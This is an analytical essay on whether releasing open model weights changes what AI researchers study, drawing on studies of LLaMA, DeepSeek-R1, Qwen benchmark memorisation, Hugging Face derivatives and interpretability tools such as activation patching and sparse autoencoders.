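If weights allow new kinds of experiment, papers should use different evidence to support claims about open models than claims about closed ones. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about AI models, allows a rough check. It contains 1,026 findings that a language model extracted from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. A second language model confirmed all the findings but disagreed with details of the main measurement in about a fifth of them.

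The catalogue sorts evidence into three types. Observational evidence describes a pattern without measuring it against anything. For example, researchers studying CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, found that it had linked the word "doll" in a caption to a part of the image showing the printed word "dollar". Correlational evidence compares measurements across models, layers or conditions, without changing anything inside the model. One such finding is that GPT-4, when asked to judge pairs of answers, shares human raters' tendency to prefer good style to factual accuracy. Interventional evidence shows that changing something inside the model significantly changes its output. Researchers might add a chosen pattern to the model's intermediate numbers and record how its answers shift.

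Interventional findings come mostly from open models, and almost none come from closed ones. This is almost true by definition, because outsiders can alter a closed model only through a fine-tuning API, if there is one. More surprisingly, most of the evidence from open models is also correlational, even though researchers could have intervened. The selection of papers should have favored interventional work, since it gave extra weight to terms such as "activation patching", a method of intervening inside a model.

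*Modelpedia* treats this as a concern because correlation reveals little about why a model behaves as it does. This judgment is a little harsh, since its correlational category also includes controlled experiments on prompts. If researchers randomly change only the name in a job application and the model's rating changes, they have shown that the name affects the rating, though not how. The catalogue also leaves out findings about models that a paper's authors trained or fine-tuned themselves, so it misses much of the most common use in the CSET sample.

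### Which conclusions each kind of access supports

Researchers often ask open and closed models the same question, but they can't always trust the answers equally. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes which scientific inferences each kind of model can support.

| Aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
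| Show that a system can do something at least once | Enough | Enough |
| Produce a solution that people can check, such as a proof | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version is fixed | Enough |
| Compare models | Only if the version is fixed and the model can run without hidden additions | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if the developer also supplies fuller output data | Enough |
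| Explain internal mechanisms | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

Which version of a model researchers study matters because companies update and retire their products. Between March and June 2023, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60 per cent. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4 for shutdown in October 2026.

A closed product may combine the language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If the product does arithmetic well, an outsider cannot tell whether the model or the calculator did the calculation. A researcher who has the weights can run the model alone.

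Most closed products return only text, but a researcher with the weights can see the probability of every possible next word. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model's predictions fit the physical world, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "leaves", which is unusual but would work, and "water", which would not. Text output may not allow this comparison, because the model's most probable word may be neither. Some APIs supply a few probabilities, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that gives them for words the researcher chooses.

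Weights let researchers measure and compare models more reliably, but researchers can ask the same questions about closed models, and many do, as the 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 show. Of the aims in the table, only the study of internal mechanisms is impossible without weights, so a release is most likely to change what people study in that area. Closed models remain the better choice for some subjects. For example, someone who wants to know how a popular chatbot affects its users has to study that chatbot.

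### What weights leave out

Undisclosed training data can mislead even researchers who have a model's weights. In 2025 several teams reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models got better at mathematics when trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. The models improved on standard tests even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Llama 3.1 gained little or nothing from the same training.

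Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen the questions in MATH-500, a widely used test, during its original training. For *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each problem. It completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also answered 53.6 per cent correctly without seeing the whole question. On a newer test, it completed none of the problems word for word and answered only 2 per cent correctly.

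They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen before. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made it worse. Arithmetic is a narrower skill than the mix of problems in MATH-500, so the comparison is imperfect. But together with the word-for-word completions, the results strongly suggest that the earlier gains came largely from memory.

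Open weights made possible both the misleading experiments and the retraining that corrected them, while the memorisation test needed only prompts. With the training data, Wu and colleagues could have searched for the test questions directly. The developers of Pythia and OLMo publish their data, training code and checkpoints. Miller and colleagues included neither model family, so their eight uses leave out experiments that depend on these materials.

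## Capabilities and applications after LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1

Miller and colleagues' sample of finished papers could not show what a release changed. A study of Meta's first LLaMA release comes closer because it follows individual researchers week by week before and after the release, but it measures how much they did, not which problems they worked on.

### GitHub activity after LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, looked for its effect on contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub records contributions as they happen, whereas papers appear months after the work they describe. A contribution can be a saved change to code (a "commit"), a proposed change to someone else's project, a code review, or a report of a problem.

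To find language-model researchers, Habibi took AI papers with public code, used a classifier to pick out those about language models, and listed everyone who had contributed to the code. He left out Meta's employees and people with no recorded activity before the release, which left about 6,400 researchers. For comparison, he used about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects outside AI, such as the Go programming language and the Godot game engine. Over 21 weeks, he compared each person's weekly contributions with their average before the release.

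In the first seven days, the researchers' activity fell significantly relative to the comparison group. It then climbed for five or six weeks and levelled off well above where it had started. Excluding that first week, Habibi's main estimate is an average rise of 120 per cent, and his estimates range from 40 to 140 per cent across different methods and periods. Activity rose by 135 per cent among academics and 89 per cent among researchers in industry.

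Commits to public projects rose less, by 37 per cent overall. Academics' public commits rose by 43 per cent, while the change for industry researchers was not statistically significant. Industry researchers' total contributions did rise, so some of their extra work may have gone into private projects.

These percentages probably overstate the growth in total work, because each is an average of individual percentages. Suppose one researcher goes from one contribution every ten weeks to one every two weeks, while another makes 20 a week throughout. The first researcher's output rises by 400 per cent and the second's doesn't change, so the average increase is 200 per cent, but their combined output rises by only 2 per cent.

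Habibi also reports two estimates based on raw counts. One is an increase of about 0.8 contributions per person per week. The other is 1.133, and he does not explain how to read it. It is probably a ratio, meaning 13 per cent more contributions than expected. Together, the two figures would then imply that people started at about six contributions a week, which is believable. If 1.133 were an ordinary coefficient, like Ψ in the study of mice, contributions would have tripled from fewer than one every two weeks. On the more plausible reading, total activity rose modestly after LLaMA, while activity among people who had been doing little rose by a large proportion.

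### Other explanations for the rise

The comparison group is the weakest part of the design. Language-model research was already booming after ChatGPT, and anything that made AI researchers busier without affecting people who work on Go or Godot would look like an effect of LLaMA. Habibi avoided using other AI researchers as the comparison because LLaMA might have affected them too. That concern is reasonable, but it means he can't separate LLaMA's effect from the wider boom.

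The researchers' activity was already rising moderately relative to the comparison group before the release. Allowing each group its own straight-line trend raises Habibi's estimate slightly, to 134 per cent. A more flexible method, which weights the comparison group so that its earlier activity resembles the researchers', gives 111 per cent. Steady growth cannot explain the result, but neither method would remove the effect of a boom that happened to accelerate in March 2023.

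OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, 18 days after the LLaMA announcement. To exclude its influence, Habibi repeated the analysis with daily data up to 13 March. He again left out the first week, so the "after" period lasts only about ten days. Activity rose by 34 per cent, or 62 per cent with the trend adjustment, and the daily figures show no jump after GPT-4 appeared. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have caused the early part of the rise, but it could have contributed to the later part.

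Even this short window includes other events. OpenAI began selling API access to the model behind ChatGPT on 1 March. The "before" period starts in late January, around the submission deadlines of two major conferences, ACL and ICML, when many researchers had just finished a paper and may have been taking a break. In the longer analysis, the NeurIPS conference deadline falls in week 11. Habibi points out that activity was just as high in week 12, but people work towards a deadline for weeks, and some keep tidying up their code afterwards.

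The dip in week 0 is also hard to explain. Habibi suggests that researchers put their projects aside to explore the new model, but most of the 6,400 could not have been exploring it yet, because Meta initially gave the weights only to approved applicants and the leak came about a week after the announcement.

A less obvious problem is that Habibi selected researchers partly by papers that appeared after LLaMA's release, because he collected the papers in January 2024. For example, of two doctoral students who were equally active in January 2023, one might start a language-model project in March and publish the code that autumn, while the other takes the spring off. Only the first, whose activity rose, is likely to count as a language-model researcher. Selecting people this way would produce some increase in activity even if LLaMA had no effect. Choosing researchers only by papers published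 before February 2023 would avoid this.

The same selection can hide a change of subject. If a computer-vision researcher switched to language models because of LLaMA, she would appear in Habibi's data only as a language-model researcher who had become more active.

Habibi acknowledges that he has no data on who used LLaMA and cannot make strong causal claims. He aims only to show that a release can stimulate research, and his results are consistent with that. They do not show which problems researchers chose, because a commit to a chatbot counts the same as a commit to a safety test.

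### A design that could detect a change of direction

A better study would follow two groups of researchers: those who used a model whose weights were later released, and those who used a model that stayed closed. For each group, it would compare work on topics that depend on access to weights with work on topics that do not, before and after the release. Nobody appears to have done this for language models, but most of the data exist.

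The study would first rate each topic by how often researchers altered or examined a model's weights to work on it before the release. The list of operations in Miller and colleagues' study could serve as a guide. Model compression would get a high rating and the political opinions of chatbots a low one. The ratings have to stay fixed afterwards. Otherwise, a team that builds the same medical chatbot as before but fine-tunes Llama instead of prompting GPT-4 would seem to have changed its topic.

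The next step is to find developers that switched from closed to open models. According to Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main site for sharing open models, the Chinese developers Baidu and MiniMax had favoured closed models but moved decisively towards open ones in 2025. Users of Anthropic's Claude, which stayed closed, could form part of the comparison group. The study would then follow everyone who had used each model family before the switch and record the topics of all their papers, whichever models those papers used. Counting only papers on the family itself would not work, because outsiders can hardly do weight-dependent research on a closed model, so such papers would increase after a release almost by definition.

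The table uses invented numbers.

| Researchers who had used | Period | Papers on weight-dependent topics | Papers on other topics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The family that opened | Before | 20 | 180 | 0.11 |
| The family that opened | After | 60 | 240 | 0.25 |
| The family that stayed closed | Before | 30 | 270 | 0.11 |
| The family that stayed closed | After | 50 | 300 | 0.17 |

The ratio grew by a factor of 2.25 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. The first factor is 1.5 times the second, so the release raised weight-dependent work by 50 per cent relative to other work. Separately, total research output grew by 50 per cent in the first group and 17 per cent in the second.

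For a change to count as a shift, this final figure should be clearly above 1, and the two groups' ratios should have moved together for a year or two before the release. If the figure is close to 1 but total output rises faster in the first group, the release increased the amount of research without changing which problems researchers chose. If neither the figure nor relative output changes, but the opened family replaces GPT-4 in papers, researchers have only switched models. Counting newcomers in the same way would show how much of any change came from people entering the field.

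The study would need the full text of papers, because many abstracts do not name the model. Dunivin has built most of the tools for this, with classifiers that search full text for model names and separate the models researchers used from those they only mentioned. The classifiers found about 2.3 million passages reporting use of a model in 21 million articles, and the code is public. The study would also need each researcher's publication history, the API terms in force on each date, and some measure of computing power. Measuring computing power is feasible, since *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) collected figures on graphics processors from papers. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) provides a precedent for the statistics by applying difference-in-differences to research topics at AI conferences.

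The main weakness of this test is that people who use a closed model can also download the newly opened one. Some of the comparison group would then respond to the release, so the test would underestimate its effect. The test would work best for a release that offered something earlier open models lacked, and DeepSeek-R1 came closer to this than most releases.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The method suits questions whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure.

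1. The model receives a question and writes a group of 16 answers, each with its working.
2. A program gives each answer a reward for a correct result and another for following the required layout. It does not mark the working.
3. The program compares each answer's reward with the others in its group.
4. The training software adjusts the weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment to keep training stable.

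The comparison in the third step is

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 answers have the right layout and 4 are correct. Counting only the reward for correctness, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the answers don't differ in reward and the model learns nothing from them, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard.

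DeepSeek first created R1-Zero by applying this method to an existing model without showing it any examples of good reasoning. During training, its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its answers became longer as it began to check its work and try alternatives. The answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training, including some for helpfulness and safety.

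The method was not entirely new. DeepSeek had introduced the formula above in 2024, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites other work from that year for the wider approach. R1 was evidence that the method could produce a model comparable to OpenAI's o1.

DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero and R1, some data samples, and several smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). It withheld most of the training data and many of the settings. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) write in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* that so many groups set out to replicate the model because of these omissions.

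### Reasoning research before and after R1

Researchers had turned to reasoning models before R1 appeared. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without publishing its weights, training method or full chain of thought. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a first report on its attempt to reproduce o1 in October, and Alibaba released the weights of its own reasoning model, QwQ, in November. A closed model had thus already drawn researchers to the subject by showing what was possible. Any estimate of R1's effect on the growth of reasoning research therefore has to exclude the growth that o1 had already started.

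*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Papers labelled "reasoning" increased from 47 of 14,399 in 2024 to 216 of 19,800 in 2025, or from about 3 in every thousand to 11. These counts do not show that DeepSeek-R1 caused the increase, and the timing does not fit well. Two of the five conferences, ICLR and CVPR, closed submissions for their 2025 meetings in autumn 2024, before DeepSeek had released the model.

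Other topics grew almost as fast in the same year. Papers on video generation rose from 20 to 84, and those on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, rose from 22 to 97. R1 probably didn't cause either increase. Papers on reinforcement learning increased from 2017 to 2025 without a sudden jump, although growth sped up near the end. Khanbayov and Kurban's method labels no 2023 papers as "reasoning", although researchers were already studying how models reason step by step, so part of the later increase may reflect a change in vocabulary.

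A narrower count shows a steeper increase. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) covers 8 papers from 2024 and 109 from 2025. These are only the papers selected for the survey, however, and a survey written at the end of 2025 would naturally concentrate on recent work.

ICLR offers a cleaner comparison because submissions for its 2025 meeting closed before R1's release and those for 2026 closed well after it. Total submissions rose from 11,603 to 19,525, according to ICLR (2026), so a topic had to grow by more than 68 per cent to increase its share. Counting reasoning papers in both sets would show how much their share changed, but it would not separate R1's influence from o1's.

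### The published method and the weights

R1's release gave other researchers a description of a method, a model that displays its reasoning, and the weights. They used these in different ways.

| Follow-on work | What it used | Did it need R1's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the reinforcement learning on another model | The description | No, but it needed another open model |
| Training smaller models on R1's worked answers | R1's outputs | Not necessarily |
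| Adapting R1 or its smaller versions | The weights | Yes |
| Examining R1's internal computations | The weights | Yes |

Much of the early work that Zhang and colleagues review belongs in the first two rows. Within days of the release, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a project to replicate DeepSeek's work (Fortune, 2025). These experiments depended on open weights but not on DeepSeek's, since groups that repeated the reinforcement learning usually started from someone else's open model, often Alibaba's Qwen. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) later gave reasons to doubt some of the gains on Qwen.

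Other groups asked R1 to solve problems, kept the solutions that passed a check, and fine-tuned smaller models on them. The resulting datasets range from 1,000 examples to 1.4 million. Light-R1 used fewer than 80,000 examples to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 73.0 per cent on the 2024 mathematics competition. DeepSeek's own model of that size, trained on 800,000 unpublished examples, scored 72.6. These groups could have collected the same material through an API that showed the model's reasoning and had terms that allowed training on it, but OpenAI offered neither for o1. The weights were still convenient because a group could generate as many solutions as its computers allowed.

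For this kind of work, the difference in what the developers of o1 and R1 disclosed and permitted therefore mattered more than whether outsiders could download the models. Similarly, the gene studies found that Celera's contracts reduced research but patents on published sequences did not.

DeepSeek-R1's training method may have steered research towards certain subjects. It needs answers that a program can check, and most of the replication datasets consist of mathematics and code. Science, logic puzzles and open-ended questions received much less attention. This resembles the streetlight effect, in which people search where it is easiest to look. Researchers could have repeated this pattern from the description alone, so publishing the method could have caused the change even if DeepSeek had not released the weights.

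Comparing R1 with Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot, could help separate the two effects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups both models with o1. Moonshot described k1.5's training in a paper the same month R1 came out but did not release the weights. If releasing R1's weights influenced what researchers chose to study, papers that build on R1 should include a much larger share of studies that examine the model's internals or adapt it than papers that build on k1.5. Shares are more informative than counts here because R1 was far more famous.

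R1 may also have influenced other developers. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many models as before. In *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026), Hugging Face traces much of the year's progress to R1. The timing is consistent with this, but Hugging Face does not show what Baidu or Tencent would have released without R1.

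### Medicine and under-served languages

In applied research, open models may lead people to new uses or only replace closed models in existing ones. In *Position*, a short paper on healthcare, Xu, Ding and Bu (2025) found 6,198 papers up to June 2024 that named a particular language model in the title or abstract, of which 404 were medical. Papers on open models dealt more often with mental health and conversation with patients, and less often with radiology and medical imaging, than papers on closed models did.

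Xu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to fine-tuning, which lets researchers adapt an open model to a particular kind of conversation. Another explanation is that GPT-4 could interpret images and the early LLaMA models could not. On that explanation, a radiologist would have chosen GPT-4 for its ability to interpret images, whether or not its weights were open. The comparison also cannot show whether the mental-health researchers took up the subject because of open models or had been working on it for years.

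Medical research with language models has drawn in people from outside computer science, according to *Deciphering Scientific Collaboration in Biomedical LLM Research* (2025), which examines publications from June 2019 to January 2025. Newcomers also entered research after the mouse agreements and the Landsat price cuts. But doctors can use ChatGPT without access to its weights, and the study mainly compares language model research with other research, so its main comparison doesn't show whether open weights drew these people in.

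Studies of open models don't always use the weights. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* tested R1 on the American medical licensing examination through DeepSeek's website, without fine-tuning. Researchers could have done the same if R1 had been closed.

Open weights should matter more for languages that commercial developers neglect, because speakers can train a model further on their own texts. Guo and colleagues, for example, say that they optimised R1 for Chinese and English and that it may reason in English when the question is in another language. *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification* tested whether several open models could sort Bengali texts into categories, including an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The researchers prompted the models, sometimes with a few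 examples, but did not train them further on Bengali. Openness gave them a choice of small models that they could run cheaply and keep unchanged. That may make a project feasible for a group with little money, but researchers were already working on Bengali text classification before any of these models existed.

Dunivin's figures show how quickly applied researchers change models. He treats papers that rely on a single model family as a rough proxy for applied work. The share of those papers using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in the first half of 2026, and Qwen's share reached 22.0 per cent. Here too, much of the change could come from researchers doing the same work with a different model.

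### Derivative models on Hugging Face

By the end of 2025, the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models. Many are derivatives, made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging existing models. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, or over 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. Alibaba's models had more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined.

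These numbers are good evidence that open weights let many people alter models. Developers with no company or university affiliation accounted for 17 per cent of downloads before 2022 and 39 per cent in 2025. Many of them compress or repackage models so that others can run them on ordinary computers. *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) argues that one repackaged version can affect adoption as much as a major new model. Such work is useful, but it mostly makes existing models easier to run.

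Download and derivative counts measure how much a model is used, not which problems researchers choose to study. A person who uploads the same model at five levels of compression adds five derivatives without asking a new research question. Automated software tests that fetch a model each time they run also add to its downloads. About half the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. Interest in a new model usually peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, less time than most research projects take.

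The most striking change of subject on Hugging Face is in robotics, and it appears in datasets rather than model weights. Robotics datasets increased from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025 and became the largest category of dataset. Hugging Face had been promoting a free robotics library and had bought a robot maker, so language-model releases may not have contributed much to the increase.

Fine-tuned models could still help show whether open weights change what researchers work on. Researchers could take a random sample of these models, find the papers that describe them, and check what each author had published before. An author who fine-tuned Qwen for Bengali after years of work on the language has a better tool for the same work, but an author who had never worked on Bengali may have found a new subject.

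## Interpretability: open models as objects of study

Researchers can use a closed model to sort Bengali texts, but they cannot see how it does so. To explain a model's behaviour from the inside, they have to read and change the numbers it computes. If open weights change what people study in any field, the effect should appear in interpretability.

### A basic experiment

A simple experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, adapted from one by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, has four steps.

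1. The researcher runs the model on the words "The truth is the". It predicts "truth" as the next word.
2. She records the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes, at one layer about halfway through.
3. She runs the same words again, but sets three of those numbers to 10 before the model uses them.
4. The remaining layers compute from the altered numbers, and the model now predicts "lie".

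As a check, she can alter three other numbers in the same way. If the prediction flips again, the first three were nothing special.

In a common variant called activation patching, the replacement activations come from running the model on a different text. Suppose a model processes a sentence about Anna, and the researcher replaces one component's activations with those from a sentence about Mary. If the model then outputs "Mary", that component probably carries information about the name.

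An API that handles only text cannot support either experiment. A user could ask for the opposite of truth and also get "lie", but the new wording changes activations throughout the model, so the researcher cannot tell which of those changes mattered. Even an API that returned activations would allow only the second step. The researcher also has to write new values in the right order while the model is computing. *OrigaMI* (2026), which describes software for such experiments, gives the example of reading one layer and using the result to decide whether to change a later layer in the same run.

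### From BERT to Gemma

Researchers studied the insides of neural networks before anyone released a large language model, because they could train small networks themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of such work between 2016 and 2019 that relied on probing. A researcher records a network's activations on many sentences, then trains a simple classifier to predict a property of each sentence, such as its length, from the activations alone. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, though the network may not use it.

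In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. So many papers examined it that the work became known as BERTology. Many researchers plotted which words BERT's attention connected. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that these plots show where information may travel but not whether the prediction depends on it.

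GPT-2 then became the standard subject of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's parts together produce a behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how the smallest GPT-2 finishes sentences about one person giving something to another. For example, "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a mango to" should end with "Mary". Wang and colleagues intervened on the model's activations and traced this answer to seven groups of attention heads, small units that move information from one word to another. Some of the 26 heads copy a name to the end of the sentence, and others stop the model from repeating "John". Researchers call a set of parts like this a circuit. TransformerLens, a free software library, made it easy to save and replace activations in GPT-2 and similar models.

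Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, made it possible to study how a model's internal parts develop during training. It is a family of models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order, with copies saved along the way. *ExpertLens* (2025) used three sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at seven points in training to follow how the models came to represent concepts. Nobody can do this with GPT-2, because OpenAI published only the finished weights. Pythia is a clear case of a release that made new questions answerable, but it did so because it included the saved copies and the data as well as the final weights.

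Google's Gemma models became popular subjects partly because Google also released tools for reading them. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes raw activations hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that redescribes the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. In outline, with *E* and *D* standing for tables of learned weights,

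features = threshold(*E* × activations + *b*)

reconstruction = *D* × features + *c*

where the threshold sets small values to zero. Training searches for the weights that minimise

(reconstruction error)² + λ × number of active features

A larger λ gives a shorter description that is less faithful to the original activations. A researcher then tries to work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

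### Free tools and the choice of topic

Once Gemma 2's weights were public, anyone could have trained sparse autoencoders on it, but a full set was expensive. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained more than 400, using over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and storing about 20 million gigabytes of activations. They released the autoencoders for free because the cost of training them was limiting research outside industry. For a university group that wanted to study features in every layer, this probably removed a larger barrier than the release of the weights had.

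Free autoencoders greatly reduce the resources needed for one style of interpretability research but don't help with the others. Under the logit model, they should therefore shift work within the field more than the weights do. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, builds on Gemma Scope's successor, Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

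Open tools could create a streetlight effect, in which researchers choose problems because tools for them are available. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the Google DeepMind team wrote that it had made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it hoped others would find them useful. It also said that ARENA, a training course, would switch its exercises to Gemma Scope 2. Newcomers may therefore learn the field through a method that its suppliers are no longer working hard to improve. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which plain prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did. Some tools, however, make it easier to switch between models. *nnterp* (2025) offers one set of commands for more than 50 model variants, so code written for GPT-2 can also run on Llama.

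The strength of the tools' influence is hard to judge because usage counts are scarce. Google DeepMind's announcement gives no figure for how many people used the first suite. Gemma 2 27B could serve as a small natural experiment, because Lieberum and colleagues released autoencoders for only three of its 46 layers (10, 22 and 34). Researchers have little reason to prefer layer 22 to layer 23 apart from the free autoencoder. If papers on this model concentrate on the three covered layers, the tools are influencing which layers researchers study, but nobody appears to have counted the papers by layer.

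### What the growth figures show

Khanbayov and Kurban's study of five leading conferences includes a count of papers on mechanistic interpretability.

| Year | Mechanistic interpretability | All papers | Per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 5.1 |

The number of papers on the topic rose 3.7-fold in the last year. Growth in the conferences alone would have added about 10 papers, so the other 63 reflect a change of direction. Some of that change could be old work under a new name, since Khanbayov and Kurban sort papers by keyword. But papers labelled simply "interpretability" also increased, peaking at 4.4 times their 2022 level, while the total number of papers grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025.

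Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the rise to a growing demand to understand models as they become larger and affect more important decisions. They do not test this explanation against others, but it has some support. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) names GPT-3 as one of the models that inspired the field. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so a closed model helped create interest in questions that outsiders could pursue only on open ones. At least nine other topics in Khanbayov and Kurban's study grew more than threefold in 2025, which also suggests a cause broader than access to weights.

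Open weights alone were evidently not enough to produce the recent surge in mechanistic interpretability research. Researchers had BERT from 2018 and every size of GPT-2 from November 2019, yet the conferences accepted only 13 papers on the subject in 2023. Wang and colleagues published their analysis of a circuit in GPT-2 three years after the model became fully available.

However, researchers did respond to the early releases, under other names such as BERTology, which was an established subject by 2020. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) examined papers from two leading language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023 and found that research on interpretability and analysis was already growing and widely cited by people outside the field. The evidence is consistent with the view that researchers outside the lab that built a model need both a reason to study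 its internals and access to its weights. On that view, the availability of weights influenced which models people examined, but rising demand had more effect on when the field took off.

### Laboratories that study their own models

A company's employees can examine its models whether or not it releases them. In 2023, DeepMind researchers tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a closed model with 70 billion parameters. Orgad and colleagues report that Anthropic analysed internal activations during a safety audit of Claude in 2025. Much of the early work applying sparse autoencoders to modern models also used proprietary models. Lieberum and colleagues complain that this made the work harder for others to build on.

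Companies can also bring in outsiders by agreement. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks in 2026 about buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

Interpretability therefore needs access to a model's internals, and public release is only one way to provide it. Without open weights, a few companies could still do this research, as could academics with small models of their own. The near-absence of interventions on closed models in *Modelpedia* suggests that release most clearly changes who can do the work and who can check it. Sorting the 100 papers from 2025 by employer and by model would show how many depended on public weights, but Khanbayov and Kurban did not do this.

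### Small models and frontier systems

Even outside researchers, who can choose any open model, tend to study weak ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded how the largest open model in each scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing earns 25 per cent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used only models that scored below 40 per cent. Much better open models were available by then, so they suspect that engineering and computing costs are part of the reason. The papers all come from one earlier survey and stop in 2024, so the gap may be different now.

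Larger models are harder to work with. A model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of graphics memory to run, so researchers must spread it over many processors and adapt their experiments to match. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing methods have remained largely incompatible with realistic use of models above 10 billion parameters on several processors.

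Cost and access don't fully explain the lag, though, because researchers who only send prompts also use older models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluate AI, most of them in medicine or across several disciplines. Between April 2023 and April 2026, the gap between the best available model and the main model tested grew from 7.6 to 22.5 points on a capability index. These researchers could have paid to use a newer model. Slow publication and old habits probably contribute to the lag in interpretability too.

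The gap matters most for work motivated by safety. Orgad and colleagues describe a tension in which people justify interpretability by the risks of powerful frontier models but apply it to other models because the frontier ones are closed.

### Do the findings transfer?

Researchers disagree about how much a small model can reveal about a large one. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares the smallest GPT-2 to the white mice of biology and says that results from it transfer easily to most language models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), which also works on GPT-2, explicitly does not claim that its observations would carry over unchanged. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, warns that such a small model may rely on entirely different mechanisms.

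*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) replicated an earlier study that gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can answer "Apple" from memory or copy "Google" from the prompt, and the earlier study found that a few specialised attention heads determine which it does. The replication confirmed this on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. On Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B, the heads were much less specialised. One contributed heavily to copying, but several contributed to recalling the fact.

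The finding also did not hold consistently within GPT-2. Over half the original prompts concerned vehicles or computers, and altering the chosen heads had little effect on prompts about subjects that were rare in the data. The final results took 57 hours of computing on one graphics processor, and tests and failed runs took about 40 more. A university group can afford that, but it could not have run the check if the models had been closed.

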